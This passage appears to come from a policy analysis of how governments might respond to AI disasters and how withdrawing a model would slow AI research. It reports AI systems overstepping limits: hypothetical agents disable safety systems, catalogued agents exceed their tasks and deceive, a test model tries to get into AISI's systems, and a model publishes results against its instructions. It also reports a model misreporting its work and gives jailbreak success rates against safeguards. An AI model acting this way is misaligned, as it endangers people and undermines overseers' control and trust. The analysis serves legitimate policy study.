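Suppose criminals get past the safeguards of a company's newest model and use it to shut down hospital computers across a country. The developer's records would probably show which accounts the criminals used. The government could order the model off the market, as it did in June, and the developer could disable it within minutes. Customers would switch to older or rival models.

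The halt could spread to other models with the same ability. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had reported. After a deadly attack, the same kind of evidence would be a reason to restrict those other models too. Officials could decide which models to restrict by testing their abilities with tests like AISI's, which two of the three OpenAI models passed and one failed. The government moved toward this in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

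Even this wider halt would probably not stop the training of new models. Hospitals and power companies would want to use the best models to find weaknesses in their own systems before the next attack, so the government would have a reason to let trusted defenders keep using them, much as it let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5. The most likely response to this disaster is therefore a halt on one model, lasting weeks or a few months.

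### A biological attack using published weights

Suppose instead that a small group spreads a dangerous virus after getting help from a model whose weights anyone can download. Investigators might not know for years which model the group used, or whether the group could have succeeded without it. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect in the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Even if investigators identified the model, nobody could disable the copies people had already saved.

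Halting that one model would achieve little, so governments would look for a wider measure. The most obvious is to forbid developers to publish the weights of any model with similar capability in biology. That ban would cover developers that had nothing to do with the attack, so it would halt one way of releasing AI rather than a single model. Governments might also tighten control over companies that make DNA to order, because an attacker needs materials as well as advice.

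Developers that keep their models on their own computers would argue that they can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. That is a real difference, but their safeguards are imperfect. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt has a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards and a 6.2% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 tries to have an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra (1 − 0.971²⁴ ≈ 0.51). The developer might close the account long before that, and an answer that gets past the safeguards may still be of little use.

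Frontier development would probably continue in companies that don't publish weights, and some of them would benefit from the ban. A halt to training all new models is more likely here than after the cyberattack, though, because an outbreak can keep killing people while officials argue about its cause. The public would also take the threat seriously. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, against 33% more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

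### Similar failures in several companies' agents

The third disaster could look like a deadlier version of summer 2026. Suppose agents from three companies are running maintenance software at chemical plants. Within a month, each disables a safety system that keeps it from finishing its task, and several hundred people die.

One company could blame a careless customer or a bad set-up. By the third accident, that explanation would be as hard to believe as coincidence was after the second MAX crash. Investigators would also find many earlier warnings. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their task and used some form of deception. In one AISI test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

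Testing each company's agent separately might not reveal the whole problem either. Andrea Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that the number of agents working together can change how they behave. Regulators would still have reason to worry even if several developers each showed that their own agent had passed its tests.

Governments would probably first try to stop agents from working unsupervised while letting people use the same models as chatbots. California did something similar when it kept Waymo's cars off freeways but not off city streets. Such a restriction would stop one use of AI across the whole industry, and companies could accept it more easily than a ban on their models. But no existing American law clearly gives officials the power to impose it, so they might have to rely on export controls and deal with one developer at a time.

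The case for also stopping frontier development is much stronger here than in the other two disasters, because training and testing can themselves be dangerous. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while developers were testing their models' hacking skills, and one of the OpenAI models was not yet on sale. Withdrawing a model from customers would not have prevented the break-ins. Regulators had no such reason to stop Boeing from developing its next aircraft, because test flights put few people outside the plane at risk.

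In August AISI reported an accident of its own, in which agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, added live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Governments might demand similar changes from developers before letting them restart the riskiest kinds of training. After hundreds of deaths they would probably insist on a longer pause, but they would be under pressure to keep it short because of competition with China.

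A complete halt to frontier development would need a new law or an agreement among developers, unless approval were already compulsory. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before companies release them widely. If this vetting became law, officials could stop every new release after a disaster by withholding approval, much as Japan's reactors stayed shut without a permanent ban. They could stop the training of new models this way only if companies also needed approval before training began.

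## What withdrawing a model does to the pace of AI research

Withdrawing a model could slow work on the next one in four ways. The company's researchers could lose the model as a tool, the company could lose revenue, it might have to move staff and computing power to repairs, and regulators could take longer to approve later models. The researchers would lose the tool only if the withdrawal covered internal use as well as sales.

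### How much research the models do

AI companies use their own models to build new ones. In October 2025 Dario Amodei said that Claude was writing about 90% of the code for most teams at Anthropic. This need not make research ten times as fast, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes a third of the time on a project and a model makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only 1.5 times as fast.

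In an Anthropic survey from August 2025, 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated on average that Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of their effect now, but it is still a reason to distrust surveys.

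In 2026, models did more of the AI research themselves. Axios reported that OpenAI had, for the first time, given other models a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In an internal test, it found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. The new schedule significantly improved results on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible.

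The same model also took actions its users did not want, so OpenAI paused internal use. It later restored limited access with closer monitoring. A developer may therefore take a research tool away from its own staff without a government order, but it has a strong reason to give the tool back.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company cancelled its release in September. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help, which would have made it attractive for research. But in the tests that led to the cancellation, it exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done, faults that would also make it a worse research assistant.

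### What the June order did inside Anthropic

The US order of June 2026 affected Anthropic's own use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it barred the company's foreign employees, except permanent residents, from both models. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that the order did not apply to Andrej Karpathy, whom Anthropic had recently hired to lead a team working on pre-training. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

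Those colleagues could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were the same model, Anthropic's newest, with different safeguards, so the researchers were without it for 14 days and the public for 19.

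There is no public estimate of how much work Anthropic lost in those two weeks. The company released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, less than three months after Fable 5, so the order can't have delayed the new version very long, though it might have delayed it slightly.

The restriction on staff may also have had a firmer legal basis than the disputed restriction on customers, because some employees work directly with the weights. The Harvard Law Review treated that case separately. If a court had overturned the restriction on customers, some of Anthropic's researchers might still have been unable to use a model that the public could use again.

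### A simple illustration

Suppose a company does research at speed r₁ with its newest model and at a lower speed r₀ with the predecessor. A ban of d days that covers internal use forces it back to the predecessor, so it does r₀ × d of work instead of r₁ × d. The ban costs it

d(1 − r₀/r₁)

days of progress, which is how long it would need to make up the difference at its normal speed. The ratios in this table are invented for illustration.

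| Speed with the predecessor (r₀/r₁) | 14-day ban | 19-day ban | 616-day ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7 days | 1 day | 31 days |
| 0.8 | 2.8 days | 3.8 days | 123 days |
| 0.5 | 7 days | 9.5 days | 308 days |

At a ratio of 0.8, a ban as long as the public suspension of Fable 5 would set the company's research back about 4 days, and one as long as the MAX grounding would set it back about 123 days. If the company may keep using the model internally, its research speed does not change, so a ban of any length causes no delay in this way.

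The Anthropic survey gives a very rough idea of what a ratio of 0.8 means. If Claude made staff 20% more productive in 2024 and 50% more productive in 2025, going back to year-old models would have left them at 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 of their speed. Companies now release models every few months, so losing only the newest one might slow them less than that, unless it is an unusually large improvement. The slowdown depends on how much better the withdrawn model is than its predecessor, not on how much research AI does in total. A company whose models did nearly all of its research would lose little speed if the predecessor were almost as good.

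A ban that covers only some of the staff slows research even less. If half of Anthropic's research had depended on the employees it had to exclude, it would have lost 1.4 days of progress over the 14 days at a ratio of 0.8, or somewhat more if their colleagues had to wait for them.

### What the formula leaves out

A long ban on one model slows a company's research only until the company has a better one. Fable 5.1 came out 81 days after the June order. If the work on it needed 81 days at full speed, it would have taken about 101 days at four-fifths of that speed. Even a 616-day ban on Fable 5 alone would have delayed Anthropic by about 20 days, because its researchers could have switched to Fable 5.1.

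A ban that also covered the internal use of every successor would delay research much more, because research gains can compound. Suppose the company's research would otherwise have doubled in speed every year, as each model helped to build a better one. If the ban holds research at four-fifths of its starting speed for 616 days, the company does only as much work as it would otherwise have done in about 348 days. It loses about 268 days, more than twice the loss the simple formula gives.

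Competitors limit how much time the whole field loses. If the nearest competitor is 30 days behind and keeps working at the same pace, the most advanced model anywhere arrives at most 30 days late, even if the banned company loses 123 days.

Discoveries also spread between companies, so a company that loses its own best model can still benefit from what other companies' models find. OpenAI's long-running model published its training method on the benchmark's public page, although its instructions were to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but competitors had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890.

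The formula also doesn't account for chips. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, a better model speeds them up less, so losing it slows them down less.

### Lost revenue

A short withdrawal probably doesn't cost a leading developer enough to slow its research. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model, but the company could keep selling them its older models. It was also preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $965 billion, and IBTimes UK reported that futures on those shares fell by 3%. If that fall reflected the company's real value, it had lost about $29 billion, but the loss was on paper and didn't come out of its research budget.

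The MAX grounding hardly reduced Boeing's research spending in 2019. An AI company may be more vulnerable because it relies on investors to pay for future training, and those investors could lose confidence during a long ban. A developer with only one successful model would be the most vulnerable.

Withdrawing a model can also speed up research, because a developer that stops serving a popular model has spare chips. It can use some of them for research until the customers return, whereas Boeing had no comparable use for its parked MAXs.

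### Staff and computing power moved to repairs

The best evidence on how much repairs slow research comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, although OpenAI paused research then and did not withdraw a product. OpenAI reported that securing its research systems took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August OpenAI had yet to move many of Astra's training and testing jobs to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. Other research and work on customer products continued.

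Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company that trains models at OpenAI's scale, so the delays to training probably mattered more.

A permanent safeguard added as a repair could eventually set research back more than a short ban, because it would keep slowing the work after the ban ended. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If all of its research needed monitoring and computing power were the only constraint, research would run at 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its former speed. At that speed, it would take about 23 days to lose as much progress as the 19-day ban in the illustration. If only a tenth of its computing power went to monitored work, the same loss would take about six months.

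But some repairs make a model more useful. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the long-running model to remember them helped it follow its users' intentions for longer. Researchers can supervise such a model less, so part of the work on the repair may have sped up OpenAI's later research.

### Slower approval of later models

After the MAX crashes, Boeing's next aircraft waited years for certification. The United States does not require approval for AI models, but an executive order of 2 June 2026 let companies voluntarily cooperate with the government on releasing frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Even voluntary cooperation can be slow. That month, OpenAI complained that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable, Axios reported.

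A review before release delays the public's access but does not necessarily delay research. OpenAI gave its staff access to Astra weeks before the launch. If a regulator had taken another two months to review it, the staff could have spent those months using a model that their competitors did not have.

A company that has to wait for approval loses revenue and learns less from users. OpenAI's tests missed problems with its long-running model that showed up in everyday use. But that use was limited and inside the company, so a developer can find some such problems while it waits.

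Requiring approval delays new models much more if a company needs it before training the next model than if it needs it only for release. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model and a regulator takes 60 days to review it. If the company needs approval only for release, it can start on the next model during the review, so every model reaches the public 60 days late. If it must wait for approval before it starts training the next model, the delays accumulate. The fifth model reaches the public 300 days late, and the company works at two-thirds of its former pace.

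A law could also require approval for internal use. OpenAI already makes Astra and similar models pass an alignment evaluation before its staff may use them, but it runs the evaluation itself and decides what counts as a pass. If a regulator made that decision, a slow review would keep the new model from researchers as well as the public. The researchers would have to use its predecessor in the meantime, with the slowdown the formula gives, and this would happen again with every new model.
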